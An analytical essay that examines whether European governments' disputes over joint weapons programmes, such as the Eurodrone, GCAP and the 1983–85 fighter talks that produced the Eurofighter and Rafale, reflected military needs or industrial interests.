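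Germany's case for a second engine was about safety over populated areas. Suppose an engine fails once in every 100,000 hours, and a fleet of 60 drones flies 1,000 hours each per year. If each drone has one engine, one fails about every 20 months, and the drone either glides to a landing or crashes. With two engines, failures are twice as frequent, but the drone can normally fly home on the remaining engine. If failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion. The real risk is higher, because bad fuel or ice can stop both at once. The partners agreed on redundancy to ease restrictions on flying over dense European cities, according to Shephard Media, and the drone should be able to take direct routes without planned emergency landing sites.

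Germany had already lost a lot of money to this problem. In 2013 it gave up Euro Hawk, a German version of a large American surveillance drone, largely because of the cost of certifying it for European airspace, even though EADS (now Airbus) supplied the sensors.

French critics thought the drone too heavy and too expensive. Air Street Press' *How not to build a drone* quotes French parliamentarians who complained of its "obesity" and blamed German specifications. Airbus' *A new class of multi-mission RPAS* gives a maximum take-off weight of about 11 tonnes, and The Defense Post reports that France judged the aircraft nearly twice as heavy as the Reaper. According to AeroMorning's *France's LPM 2026 Shift Signals Strategic Drift Away from Eurodrone*, critics argued that a second engine raises the purchase price, fuel use and maintenance needs, and that rivals such as the American MQ-9B fly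 with one. The MQ-9B's maker also designed it for civil airspace, so two engines are not the only way to meet the safety aim. Airbus, however, told Informa Markets (2021) that two engines would help civil certification and reduce the drone's lifetime cost.

France did not reject the aim. The French Ministry of Defence's *Eurodrone* fact sheet lists reliability high enough to fly in European airspace among the drone's features. But France had used its Reapers mostly over the Sahel, where a falling aircraft endangers far fewer people than it would over the Ruhr. It is understandable that French officers would pay less than German ones for the same reduction in risk.

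The choice of engine supplier gives little support to the idea that Germany wanted two engines for industrial reasons. Airforce Technology reports that in March 2022 Airbus chose the Catalyst engine from Avio Aero, an Italian company owned by General Electric of the United States, over an engine from France's Safran. A German company makes the propellers, but that is a much smaller contract. The two-engine requirement still had industrial effects, since it doubled the number of engines Avio Aero would sell and gave Airbus a larger aircraft to lead. But a government can want a second engine for safety and also welcome the benefit to a company, so the industrial gain is poor evidence of its motive.

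In 2026 France's objection changed. According to Table.Media's *Euro drone* (2026), it was negotiating an exit by February. In April an update to its military planning law removed one Eurodrone system planned for 2030 and six planned for 2035. *Airbus remains 'positive' on Eurodrone, despite likely French exit* (Jennings, 2026) quotes the reasoning that the drone had proved "less suited for high-intensity warfare" and that France could now turn to a "sovereign sector of lower-cost theatre drones". The first reason is military and the second at least partly industrial. ntv's *Airbus und Dassault sollen auch bei Drohnenprojekt streiten* (2026) offered the simpler explanation that France was cutting its budget.

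The military reason is plausible on its own. France's air force chief called the Eurodrone "yesterday's drone that we can get tomorrow". Militarnyi's *France Negotiating Withdrawal from Eurodrone Program* links his remark to a further delay of about five years. In *The Drone War*, the French senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) report that Ukraine produced 4.5 million drones in 2025, and complain that France had planned to spend nearly 90 per cent of its drone money on a handful of major programmes, including the Eurodrone. A slow aircraft that worked over the Sahel may not last long against Russian air defences, whoever builds it.

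The French decision also hurt Dassault, because fewer French orders meant a smaller share of the work under *juste retour*. *Dassault, Airbus in new Eurodrone row after fighter collapse, sources say* (2026) reports that the company was seeking compensation from Airbus. The cancellation makes it less likely that France had been arguing about the drone mainly to protect Dassault. Other French companies may gain, however, because the updated law provides for a French drone to replace the Reapers.

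The programme continues, but France's place in it is unclear. *ILA 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reports that in June Airbus still described France as a full industrial partner and future customer. The following month Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, said that Airbus had told his company "to get out" and that Dassault did not agree, according to Airforce Technology. In November the German parliament's budget committee added €798.9 million in spending and future commitments, which *Eurodrone* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) attributes to design changes and a new division of costs, the latter probably linked to France. Germany is still paying for a two-engined drone after the drone's main critic cancelled its order. That is consistent with a sincere requirement, but also with a wish to keep Airbus's engineers employed.

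### Whether a military reason can always be found afterwards

On 1 July 2026 Trappier told the French Senate that the Eurodrone might be "a fairly easy target" in a future war, as Jennings (2026) reports in *Dassault questions continued relevance of Eurodrone*. Trappier may well be right, but Dassault was already in dispute with Airbus over its share. Sceptics of the military explanation expect military arguments to coincide with industrial disputes in this way, because a competent staff or company can find an operational reason for almost any preference.

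The objection justifies distrusting arguments that first appear during a dispute. It is weaker against decisions that governments made beforehand or against their own industries' interests. Germany abandoned Euro Hawk because of certification problems, years before it argued with France about engines, and German industry lost work as a result. Britain and Italy bought American transports because their old ones were wearing out, although a European aircraft would have given their companies more work. If a navy already has a carrier, its catapult's limits existed before the negotiations, although the government could still choose to buy a different aircraft for the ship.

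Sceptics of stated military needs can always find an industrial motive after the event, because every weapon has a maker. An Italian company won the Eurodrone's engine contract, and a determined sceptic can call that a reward for Italy's support. If a German company had won, that would have looked like proof that Germany wrote the requirement for its own industry. Because the industrial explanation fits either result, the Italian company's win is not evidence for it.

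The sceptics have the stronger argument on deadlines. Britain first wanted its new fighter in service in 1987, then in 1992, and eventually planned for 2002. Hayward acknowledges that the delay may have arisen because joint programmes are slow, rather than because military needs changed. Even so, when an air force can wait fifteen years longer than it said it could, its partners have good reason to doubt the next date it calls essential.

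## The case that control of the design is itself a military need

The third view is that control of the design is part of the operational requirement, alongside range and weight, because forces may have to change a weapon in the middle of a war. On this view, a motive can be both military and industrial, whereas the arguments so far depend on separating the two.

Moravcsik is sceptical of this argument but gives a good example of it. During the Falklands war of 1982, the British fleet had no airborne radar to warn it of low-flying Argentine aircraft. The British company Westland fitted a modified radar to Sea King helicopters in under three months. The helicopters reached the South Atlantic only after the fighting had ended, but a country that had to ask a foreign manufacturer for the work would probably have waited longer.

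The British defence ministry reasons in the same way about new aircraft. *Five Innovations that Make Defence Procurement Faster and Cut Cost and Risk*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, quotes the ministry linking its choice over future equipment, including the upkeep and upgrading of existing equipment, to a dynamic industrial base. The statement is about military choice, but it is also an argument for giving British companies work. People who hold the third view see no contradiction, because they count the engineers who can change a weapon as part of the country's defences.

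### What a country may need permission to do

A modern fighter identifies an enemy radar by comparing its signal with a stored library, which is part of the aircraft's mission data. If the enemy changes the signal, someone has to update the library and perhaps the software that searches it. An air force that writes its own mission data can start the same night, while one that depends on the manufacturer has to hand over its recordings, revealing what it has collected, and wait behind other customers. Italy had some experience of this dependence with the American F-35. Marrone (2025), in *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK*, reports that limited technology transfer and "black boxes", components that a customer may use but not open, frustrated the Italians involved.

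To be free to modify a weapon, a country needs the technical data, the right to make changes, and experienced engineers. Suppose country B wants to hang a heavier missile of its own under a joint fighter. It needs to know what load the wing can bear, how air flows around the missile on release, and how the aircraft's computer passes a target to it. Without this information, B would have to repeat years of tests. It also needs the right to change the software, or it could work out that the missile would fit and still be unable to use it. If it has no experienced engineers, it will have to hire someone else's. The need for engineers makes the military case start to look like industrial policy, since engineers stay experienced only if they have aircraft to work on.

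Security of supply is easier to buy without a design office. If a fleet at war uses five of some component a day and has 300 in store, it can fly for 60 days before it depends on the factory. The government can insist on a production line at home, or it can buy another 300 components and extend that to 120 days. Marrone's study suggests spreading production of a joint fighter over several sites, citing the disruption that Russia's war in Ukraine caused to supply chains. Moravcsik lists the same duplication of production lines among the inefficiencies commonly blamed on joint programmes. A government that wants a duplicate line for military reasons should be able to explain why a larger stockpile would not do.

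The case for control is strongest for aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. Before an aircraft can carry one, the state that owns the weapon has to certify that the aircraft can hold, arm and release it safely, which requires detailed knowledge of the aircraft's wiring and software. Later changes to either may require new tests. If a German company had design authority over France's next nuclear-armed fighter, France might need that company's agreement, and possibly the German government's, to alter an aircraft on which its deterrent depends.

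This argument does not apply to every partner. German aircraft carry American nuclear bombs under a NATO arrangement, so the United States has to certify the aircraft whoever designs them. Germany helped to design the Eurofighter, yet in 2022 it chose the F-35 for the nuclear role, partly to avoid a long certification. Britain has its own nuclear weapons but, as Moravcsik notes, relies on the United States for nuclear technology. So even a nuclear power may accept considerable dependence on an ally it trusts.

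### Germany's block on Eurofighters for Saudi Arabia

Partners also need each other's consent to export. In March 2018 Saudi Arabia, which had already bought 72 Eurofighters, signed a preliminary agreement with Britain for 48 more. Britain would lead the sale, but German factories make major parts of every Eurofighter, including the centre fuselage, and those parts need German export licences. That same month a new German coalition agreed to stop approving arms exports to countries directly involved in the war in Yemen. In October Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and Germany halted all arms exports to Saudi Arabia.

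The block on the Eurofighters lasted more than five years. In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz was still ruling out a sale any time soon. In January 2024 Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said during a visit to Israel that the government no longer opposed one. She pointed out that Saudi forces had been shooting down missiles that the Houthi movement in Yemen fired at Israel.

The dispute shows that a partner can veto an export, and that its decisions are hard to predict over the forty years or so that a fighter stays in service. It is weaker evidence that Britain had a military need to control the design, because the Royal Air Force could fly, arm and repair its own Eurofighters throughout. Britain went without an export order, which affects its forces only indirectly. Exports lower the price of each aircraft, so an air force that could afford 90 might be able to afford 100.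 A minister can fairly call those ten extra aircraft a military benefit, but by that reasoning almost any sale could count as a military requirement. The Saudi air force had a stronger claim to military harm, since it could not enlarge its fleet as planned.

Germany could also say that it was exercising its own control over who would drop bombs from aircraft with German parts. This makes export permission different from access to software. Giving every partner a copy of the source code increases each one's control and leaves them all able to use their own copies, whereas letting every partner export freely takes away each one's say over where its components end up. The problem may recur in the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme. RUSI's *FCAS* warns that Saudi Arabia might be unable to join if Germany joined and kept its traditional reluctance over exports to the region.

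### GCAP and the freedom to modify

That programme, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), is an attempt to promise every partner control from the start. Britain, Italy and Japan launched it in December 2022 and want the first aircraft in 2035. Each has a one-third share, whereas Italy had 15 per cent of the Tornado and 21 per cent of the Eurofighter. Marrone describes two founding principles, "Freedom of Action" and "Freedom of Modification", meant to give each country full operational and technological sovereignty over the core aircraft. In practice, according to the trade publication Aerospace Innovations, this includes being able to integrate weapons of one's own choice and load one's own mission data quickly. Tony Osborne of Aviation Week told a UK parliamentary committee that the aircraft should offer more of both freedoms than earlier generations and be easier to upgrade in stages.

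Japan's route into GCAP fits the third view well. In 2018 Lockheed Martin offered it a hybrid of two American fighters, the F-22 and F-35. According to Marrone's study, Japan refused because the company would disclose too little of the technology. Japan had depended on the United States to develop its earlier F-2 fighter and wanted more autonomy this time. It still wanted some American involvement, and in 2020 it chose Lockheed Martin to support the integration of its new aircraft. But the refusal also preserved a leading role for Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, so it doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

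The three governments built equality into the institutions as well. A treaty set up an intergovernmental agency, and the post of chief executive rotates among the countries every three years. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company, Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement, own a joint venture called Edgewing. Industry announced Edgewing's launch in June 2025, and the venture shares a headquarters in Reading with the agency (Italian Ministry of Defence, 2025). A mechanism within the agency is supposed to ease exports, and in March 2024 Japan's cabinet relaxed its rules so that Japan could sell the fighter directly to other countries.

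However, a country does not need an equal share of the work to be free to modify the design. It could do 10 per cent of the work and hold a complete set of data, and even a third of the work would not guarantee access to its partners' software. The governments sought both equal shares and freedom to modify, which suggests that they wanted industrial benefits as well as control, and they have made little effort to hide this. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025) lists national sovereignty in combat air and a boost for the domestic defence industry as separate benefits that GCAP promises Britain.

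The promise of control has itself caused a dispute. In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, said that Britain needed to bring down its "barriers of selfishness", and that Italy had removed its own completely and Japan almost completely. Forces News pointed out that he did not specify which technology Britain was withholding. In January 2026 he told Kington (2026) that nothing had changed, and called it "madness" to keep technology from allies. He had ordered Leonardo to share its technology in the hope that others would follow.

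Crosetto's complaint fits both a military and an industrial reading. If Italy cannot see how a British component works, it cannot modify that part of the aircraft in a war. But access to British designs would also help Leonardo compete with BAE Systems for the next contract. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Minister Crosetto on official visit to London* quotes him asking his British and Japanese counterparts for "a clear picture on technology and work-share", combining the two in one request. To separate them, we would need to know what Italy had asked for. A request for interface documents and source code would suggest that Italy wanted to modify this aircraft. A request for the research and manufacturing methods behind a stealth coating would suggest that it wanted to design the next one, although it might need some of that knowledge for repairs.

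Britain could defend its secrecy, and Italy could object to it, by appealing to the same founding principle of GCAP, national freedom of action and modification. According to Marrone's study, the companies will handle some technologies separately to preserve these freedoms, while Italy needs extensive sharing to preserve them. Adding partners would make agreement harder, since three countries have six one-way flows of technology to agree on and four would have twelve. Edgewing's chief executive, Marco Zoff, nevertheless insists that it can take in more industrial partners without undue delay, according to Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter*.

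By late 2026 the programme was moving ahead after trouble over money. Britain had delayed its defence investment plan for months, and the partners kept work going with a £686 million stopgap contract that ran out on 30 June. Japan's prime minister reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain over the delay. Britain published the plan on the day the stopgap expired, with £8.6 billion for GCAP over four years, and on 3 July the partners announced a £4.6 billion contract for Edgewing (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Italy's estimate of its own design and development costs had meanwhile risen from €6 billion in 2021 to €18.6 billion.

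In October Edgewing opened an engineering site in Turin, and West (2026), in *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*, expected British and Japanese sites to follow within months. Crosetto welcomed Canada as an observer in July, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Gcap*. In November Italy confirmed that it had proposed observer status for Germany as a step towards full membership, according to D'Urso (2026) in *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions*.

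GCAP has therefore outlasted the Franco-German-Spanish fighter, but its main promise, that partners will be able to modify the aircraft, is still untested. The July contract covers 18 months of work to complete the concept and assessment phase and advance the detailed design. No partner has an aircraft yet, and the companies have not yet handed over much of what the partners would need to modify one.

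### How much control is worth paying for

Moravcsik put the price advantage that American fighter makers gained from longer production runs at 20 to 50 per cent. On the third view, a government that pays more for a national or joint design may be insuring itself against a foreign refusal in wartime. Those who take the industrial view tend to dismiss the extra spending as waste.

Nobody can say what control of the design is worth as insurance. Suppose 100 fighters cost €80 million each from abroad and €100 million each at home, so that control costs an extra €2 billion. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the foreign supplier will refuse vital help in a war during the aircraft's life, the extra cost is worth paying only if a refusal would do more than €40 billion of damage. If the chance is 1 per cent, the damage would have to exceed €200 billion. A minister who wants the national fighter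 can always justify it by assuming a higher probability or a worse war. The same reasoning would also support domestic production of much simpler equipment, such as boots.

Moravcsik answers that governments do not act as though they believed this, since security rarely decides what they buy. To show that few weapons are off limits to foreign suppliers, he cites Peter Levene, then Britain's head of defence procurement, who gave a short list of goods that Britain would not open to cross-border competition. He also points out that supposedly European weapons contained a lot of foreign technology. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the Tornado's components were of American origin, depending on the version, and the aircraft relied on American licences for 146 essential technologies. Although Britain, Germany and Italy had authority over the design, they needed Washington's permission for parts of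 it.

This is a good answer to the claim that control requires a wholly national weapon, but it is less convincing against a modest version of the third view. If a government can buy most goods abroad on good terms, with the data and the right to make changes, there will be few that it refuses to buy abroad on any terms. Moravcsik's argument also dates from 1990, when he estimated that electronics already made up 35 to 60 per cent of the cost of modern aircraft and that the share was rising quickly. Much of what an air force now needs to change in a hurry is software, so a supplier that keeps the source code can withhold more than it could then.

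Dependence can also be expensive in peacetime. When a European consortium sought to build an American air-to-air missile under licence, the American companies first asked for a fee of 25 per cent and settled for 13 per cent, when the usual fee was 3 to 5 per cent. Avoiding such fees is a sound reason to keep an alternative supplier, but it is a financial reason, and a government that calls it a military need is using the term too loosely.

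### How to tell a need for control from protection of a company

The most useful evidence would be how a government responds when it is offered full data rights under a foreign lead. Suppose A's company leads the joint fighter, and A offers B the source code, drawings and test results, the right to alter its own aircraft, a licence to make spare parts and advance consent to exports. If B wants control for military reasons, it should consider the offer seriously. If B still insists that its own company lead, it is probably protecting the company.

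B's one respectable reply is that data are of little use to a country whose engineers have never designed a fighter. But in the Falklands case, Britain could quickly change the Sea King, an American design, because Westland built it under licence and knew it thoroughly. The comparison is imperfect, since a fighter is harder to alter safely than a helicopter, but it supports paying for a capable engineering team more than it supports insisting on the lead.

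Looking at what countries without an aircraft industry ask for would also help. If their air forces pay extra for source code and the right to fit other weapons, they presumably want control for its own sake. If only countries with fighter companies make these demands, the industrial explanation is more likely, although larger powers may also want control because they expect to fight alone more often.

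The GCAP partners' existing purchases give mixed evidence that control is a military need. All three fly the F-35, whose black boxes annoyed Italy, and Italy plans to operate 115 of them and Japan 147. They would not have bought so many if they regarded control as indispensable in every fighter. They may think it enough to have one type that they can alter freely and another that they cannot, which is a sensible way to limit the risk. But this means they trade control against price and performance, as they do with range.

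The third view also does not easily explain disputes over an aircraft's weight. A government that needs source code or freedom to export can ask for it directly, as the GCAP partners have done. Insisting that the aircraft weigh ten tonnes instead of twelve would not help it get either one, unless the lower weight also meant that its own company would design the aircraft.

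## Testing the claim on the European fighter talks of 1983–85

From 1983 to 1985 Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain tried to agree on a joint fighter for the mid-1990s. They argued about its weight, its engines and whether it should fly from aircraft carriers, and France dropped out in August 1985. The other four countries built the Eurofighter Typhoon, and France built the Rafale. Moravcsik counted these talks among the failures that industrial rivalry caused. Many of the British government's papers are now open, so researchers can compare what ministers demanded of each other with what they wrote in private.

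### Five tests and their weaknesses

The user test is whether the service that would use a feature asked for it. If a government demands a carrier-capable fighter but its navy wants a different aircraft, the demand probably came from somewhere else. But a service may ask for a feature because a supplier suggested it, and a ministry can be right about a need that its admirals have not put in writing.

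The timing test is whether a government raised the feature before or after the talks on work-share and leadership stalled. A demand first made after they stalled looks like a bargaining chip, though engineers sometimes discover real problems late. An early demand proves little if the same companies had clashed over leadership in a previous project.

The concession test is based on which offers changed the parties' positions. If a government still refuses after its partners have nearly met its military figures, it probably cares more about something else. But negotiators rarely change one thing at a time, and the last small gap may matter militarily, as when a ship's catapult limits an aircraft's weight.

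The exit test compares the fighter a country demanded during the talks with the one it built after leaving. A country that really wanted a small fighter should build one once it is free to choose. But a country usually builds what its company has already designed, so it would also build a small fighter if it had written the requirement to fit that design. A match therefore cannot show whether the need was sincere.

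The prediction test compares what each government would want if it cared only about its companies with what it would want if it cared only about geography, its existing aircraft and its likely enemies. The better explanation is the one whose predictions come closer to the governments' actual positions. The two sets of predictions often agree, because companies design for their home air force, and where they do, the test can't show which explanation is better. The test also leaves out money. A finance ministry may want a lighter aircraft simply because it costs less.

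### What each country brought to the talks

The fullest account of the talks is Ritchie's *Eurofighter Typhoon* (2025), a study for the RAF's historical branch. It relies heavily on British files, so its account of French motives is mostly based on British officials' guesses. Those officials did, however, write frankly about Britain's motives.

An earlier proposal, the European Combat Aircraft, collapsed in 1981 over money, differing requirements, project leadership and the choice of engine, although British Aerospace, Dassault and the German company MBB had broadly agreed on its shape. The quarrel over leadership therefore began before the talks of 1983–85.

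The air forces did have different needs. *NATO Armaments Cooperation* (Sancho Gonzalez, 1990), written by a Spanish air force major, describes them. Britain had to replace its Phantom fighters and Jaguar ground-attack aircraft, and asked for an aircraft of about 11 tonnes with two engines of at least 89 kilonewtons (kN) each. France already had the Mirage 2000 for air combat and mainly needed a successor to its own Jaguars, so it preferred an aircraft of 8.5 tonnes with engines of about 84 kN. Germany and Italy were replacing fighters and sided more with Britain. Spain had just bought American F-18s and had no specific requirements.

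These are ordinary military differences, but Sancho Gonzalez adds a commercial one. France wanted the new aircraft to enter service after the late 1990s so that it would not interfere with exports of the Mirage 2000.

Both France and Britain also had a company to protect. Dassault had been working on its next fighter, the ACX, since 1978. According to Theatrum Belli's *L'épopée du Rafale*, the French government ordered a demonstrator on 13 April 1983 and split the cost equally with industry. The five air staffs held their first joint meeting sixteen days later. In May, the British defence ministry and British Aerospace agreed to share the cost of a rival demonstrator. In The Aviation Historian, Hayward quotes a Treasury memo of April 1982 warning that without a new fighter British Aerospace would "forfeit its design capability" in conventional combat aircraft. British ministers therefore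 had much the same reason as French ones to want their own company in a leading role.

### From a warning to a weight limit

In July 1983 the British defence ministry's head of sales warned that France would probably try to lead the design of the airframe and to base the engine on the M88, a new design from the French engine maker SNECMA. The official believed that Britain and France had managed to build the Jaguar together only because France led the design, and that France had left the Tornado programme because it was not leading the design. The official was not a neutral judge, since the job involved selling aircraft in competition with Dassault. But the warning came before the five air forces had exchanged performance figures, and both predictions proved right.

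The engine dispute appeared that November. The other four countries gave priority to air combat, while France put more emphasis on ground attack and raised the possibility of flying from carriers. The four wanted each engine to produce at least seven tons of thrust (about 69 kN) and were willing to adapt an existing engine. France treated seven tons as the maximum and wanted a completely new engine. Ritchie points out that an existing engine would have left SNECMA with a marginal role at best.

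At a tense meeting in London later that month, the French delegation made four long telephone calls to Paris and returned the next day ready to compromise. In December the five air chiefs ratified an outline staff target, which recorded the differences over role and thrust without resolving them.

In Madrid in July 1984, ministers chose a basic mass empty of 9.5 tonnes for the aircraft, which is roughly its weight without fuel or weapons. Michael Heseltine, the British defence secretary, called this a compromise between the 8.5 tonnes that France first favoured and the roughly 10.5 tonnes that British military advisers thought necessary. The Christian Science Monitor's *Five West European states to co-produce fighter plane* put the potential business at 800 to 1,000 aircraft and about $15 billion.

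According to a later British brief, the ministers cared about the aircraft's weight only as a rough measure of how sophisticated, and therefore how expensive, it would be. The weight limit was already a proxy for cost rather than for anyone's work-share.

France treated the 9.5-tonne weight limit as a ceiling, while the others expected the aircraft to gain another quarter of a tonne during development. In October the air chiefs signed a full staff target. Britain had accepted the lowest level of agility in the outline to keep France involved. By the end of the month, the companies had concluded in an interim study that a 9.5-tonne aircraft could not meet the target. France later proposed changing the target, while Britain wanted to change the weight.

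### Whose engine each figure suited

By November 1984 France was asking for 80 to 82 kN from each engine and the other four countries for 90 kN. The industrial proposals of February 1985 closely matched these figures, with SNECMA offering an engine of 81 kN and Rolls-Royce, Germany's MTU and Italy's Fiat offering one of 90 kN. France also rejected a standard engine bay that could have held a British or American engine instead.

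Britain had its own reasons for wanting a big engine. Rolls-Royce asked for 93 kN of thrust, with room to grow to 100, so that it could compete with an American engine. In February 1985 Heseltine told the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that only Britain needed the larger engine to refit its Tornado interceptors later in their lives. That was a military need, but for a different aircraft, and Britain's partners would have shared the cost of developing the engine.

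A lighter aircraft needs less thrust, so the argument over thrust need not have been only about suppliers. Two engines of 82 kN in an aircraft of 9.5 tonnes give 17.3 kN per tonne. The version the British staff had in mind in March 1985 had two engines of 92 kN and would have weighed about 10.65 tonnes with all its British equipment, which also gives 17.3 kN per tonne. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out fuel and missiles and the two sides allowed for growth differently, but it suggests that each side had a consistent design in mind and that the small French engine followed from the small French aircraft as well as from SNECMA's needs.

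The official proposal was for 9.75 tonnes. The British officer responsible for air requirements advised that the higher figure of 10.65 tonnes "need not be agreed internationally", because each country could add its own equipment to a common aircraft of 9.75 tonnes. British officials often complained that France was rigid about weight, but a country that cared about weight had good reason to insist on a firm limit if its partners planned to exceed it, whether or not French officials knew of this plan.

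### The carrier requirement returns

The five countries had agreed to leave naval needs out of the feasibility studies. In February 1985 the French study mentioned them anyway, and in April French officials again demanded a fighter that could operate from carriers. They argued that the catapult, arrestor gear, deck and aircraft lift of the carrier *Foch* limited the aircraft to less than 9.75 tonnes in service, a wing of 49 square metres and engines of 82 kN. The other countries' armaments directors replied that the French Navy had not signed the staff target, and that they had told industry to ignore any naval requirement.

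The ship's catapult and lift could plausibly explain the first two limits. The limit on thrust is harder to explain, because extra thrust helps an aircraft take off from a short deck and climb away after a missed landing. A more powerful engine is usually heavier and burns more fuel, so the ship might limit thrust indirectly. But of these limits, the one on thrust helped SNECMA most and had the weakest basis in the needs of *Foch*. In June, French negotiators informally went as high as 87 kN.

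The French Navy's preference makes the demand look weaker still. The navy needed to replace its ageing Crusader fighters, and it preferred the American F-18, which weighs more than ten tonnes empty, to a naval version of the Rafale. It may have been willing to fly the F-18 from French carriers with less fuel or fewer weapons, and a quick purchase would have spared it a long wait. Even so, its preference is hard to reconcile with the argument that a carrier fighter had to weigh less than 9.75 tonnes.

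France's interest in the engine is explicit in French accounts. IRSEM's *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l'Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon*, a short history by French military researchers, reports that France wanted a lighter, carrier-capable aircraft equipped with the M88. Asking for the M88 by name, rather than specifying the thrust the air force needed, meant choosing a supplier.

### Who would lead, and who would get the work

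Dassault refused technical discussions with the other four aircraft companies over the winter, so in February 1985 ministers received two designs instead of one. Heseltine told Thatcher that the airframes were "very similar" and that the significant difference was the French proposal's engine, which was about a tenth smaller. The other companies would have found it hard to narrow even that gap while Dassault refused to discuss its design.

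Britain also sought industrial advantage. On 7 May the Cabinet's defence and overseas committee set the terms on which Britain would enter the next phase. These included equal development shares of about 25 per cent for Britain, France and Germany, and an engine of at least 92 kN. The larger engine served both the RAF and Rolls-Royce. British leadership was not a condition, but ministers were to make every effort to secure the engine lead for Rolls-Royce and to prevent France's Dassault from leading on the airframe.

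In June the heads of the British, German, Italian and Spanish aircraft companies wrote to their defence ministers that the main differences had so far taken the form of technical arguments about weight and performance. They added that their engineers could not resolve these arguments because Dassault aimed to lead the project. This is almost exactly the proxy claim, made while the talks were still going on. But four competitors of Dassault would be expected to write this, and their letter also objected on technical grounds that the French aircraft was too small to meet the staff target.

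French officials stated their industrial demands openly when ministers met in London on 17 and 18 June. They asked for a joint design office in Paris, responsible for integrating the whole aircraft, and for a French technical director. In return, they offered Britain leadership of one of the industrial consortia. Heseltine rejected this as French domination. The following day he told MPs that ministers had been able to narrow the options (Hansard, 1985), but he had written to Thatcher that a solution acceptable to both Britain and France was "difficult to see".

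A design office in Paris might have met a military need for control as well as Dassault's wish to lead. But France was refusing an equal partnership in which its engineers would have done about a quarter of the development work. The demands Ritchie describes were also for the office and the post, rather than for technical data or the right to make changes.

The best-known French demand was for 46 per cent of the work. Some later accounts, including the EurAsian Times' *France Is An Unreliable Partner?*, attribute it to France itself. Sancho Gonzalez, writing five years after the talks, attributes it to Dassault, which in June 1985 wanted leadership of the project and a 46 per cent share. British Aerospace called this unthinkable.

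Heseltine's minute to Thatcher on 18 June does not contain the figure. He reported movement towards development shares of 24.5 per cent each for Britain, France and Germany, 16.5 per cent for Italy and 10 per cent for Spain. France asked for more, arguing that its navy would need additional aircraft, but it was willing to consider leaving the matter until the countries set production shares.

Naval orders could not have justified a 46 per cent work-share. If the five countries bought 1,000 aircraft and France took 24.5 per cent, it would order 245. Adding the 86 Rafales that the French Navy later planned to buy would raise the French order to 331 out of 1,086, or about 30 per cent. To reach 46 per cent, France would have needed to order about 640 aircraft while the others ordered 755. Dassault may have been counting foreign sales it expected to bring in. British Aerospace had already objected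 in December 1984 to basing work-share on notional exports. The 46 per cent figure is therefore good evidence of what Dassault wanted, but the French government's documented request was much more modest, and the government tied a bigger share directly to the carrier requirement.

### The near-miss of July 1985

The ministers gave themselves until 15 July to find a common design. A week before the deadline, Britain invited the air staffs to compare different engines and wings in simulations at Warton, a British Aerospace site. Britain, Germany and Italy concluded that the fighter needed a wing of 50 square metres and engines of 91.7 kN. Spain thought 87 kN was enough. The French delegation declined to use the simulator and asked for another six to twelve months of studies.

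British officials suspected that the delay was deliberate, because every year without a European rival helped Dassault sell Mirages. But France had some reason to distrust tests on a competitor's premises. Dassault also told the other companies that it could start the next phase immediately if they used its design.

The deadline passed with two industrial reports instead of one. On 23 July Germany offered a compromise of 9.75 tonnes, 90 kN of thrust and 50 square metres of wing area. France replied with about 87 kN and 49 square metres. The two sides' figures for engine thrust and wing area had changed as follows:

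| | France | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| November 1984 | 80–82 kN, 47.5 m² | 90 kN, 50 m² (four countries) |
| March–April 1985 | 82 kN, 49 m² | 92 kN, 51 m² (four companies) |
| June 1985 | 84 kN | 91.7 kN (Britain, Germany and Italy) |
| 23 July 1985 | 87 kN, 49 m² | 90 kN, 50 m² (German compromise) |
| 26 July 1985 | No new offer | 89 kN, 49.5 m² (private British and German minimum) |

By 26 July Heseltine and the German defence minister, Manfred Wörner, were privately willing to accept 89 kN and 49.5 square metres. That left a gap of about 2 per cent in thrust and 1 per cent in wing area. The French air chief had seen larger differences disappear in the previous six months.

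The industrial positions had not converged in the same way. At the meeting on 23 July, the French representative questioned the equal work-shares that the French defence minister, Charles Hernu, had seemed to accept. Only two of Heseltine's five final terms concerned the aircraft's performance or weight. The other three required a new design not derived from any one country's, about a quarter of the development each for Britain, France and Germany, and a headquarters in Munich with the senior posts shared out. He also wanted British Aerospace to have a share of the front fuselage and flight testing, and Rolls-Royce to develop the high-pressure turbine.

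France never had to answer this offer. Wörner proposed one more meeting of ministers, but it did not take place, and President François Mitterrand refused to see Heseltine. The armaments directors met in Turin on 1 August and talked into the early hours of 2 August. Britain, Germany and Italy then signed an agreement for a 9.75-tonne fighter with 90 kN engines and a 50-square-metre wing. Spain joined in September.

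The French government may have been divided. While the directors were meeting in Turin, the French prime minister told Thatcher that Mitterrand strongly favoured the joint fighter but that France's "technicians" opposed it. He may have said this to soften the break, but Heseltine had already written in February that Hernu wanted to cooperate and was under great pressure from industry, trade unions and perhaps other ministries, which would accept a joint aircraft only under clear French leadership.

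### What the two sides built

The Rafale largely matched what France had asked for. After the break, Dassault made the production aircraft smaller than its demonstrator, as the French air force wanted. A naval version first flew in December 1991 and landed on the carrier *Foch* in 1993. In 2001 it became the first Rafale to enter service, and the French Navy has flown it from *Charles de Gaulle* ever since.

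The engine is the clearest case. The production Rafale has two M88s with about 75 kN of thrust each, less than France asked for at any point in 1985 and close to the seven tons it had wanted in 1983. French negotiators had apparently asked for much more thrust than they wanted in order to keep the talks alive, and France returned to its earlier preference once it was developing the aircraft alone.

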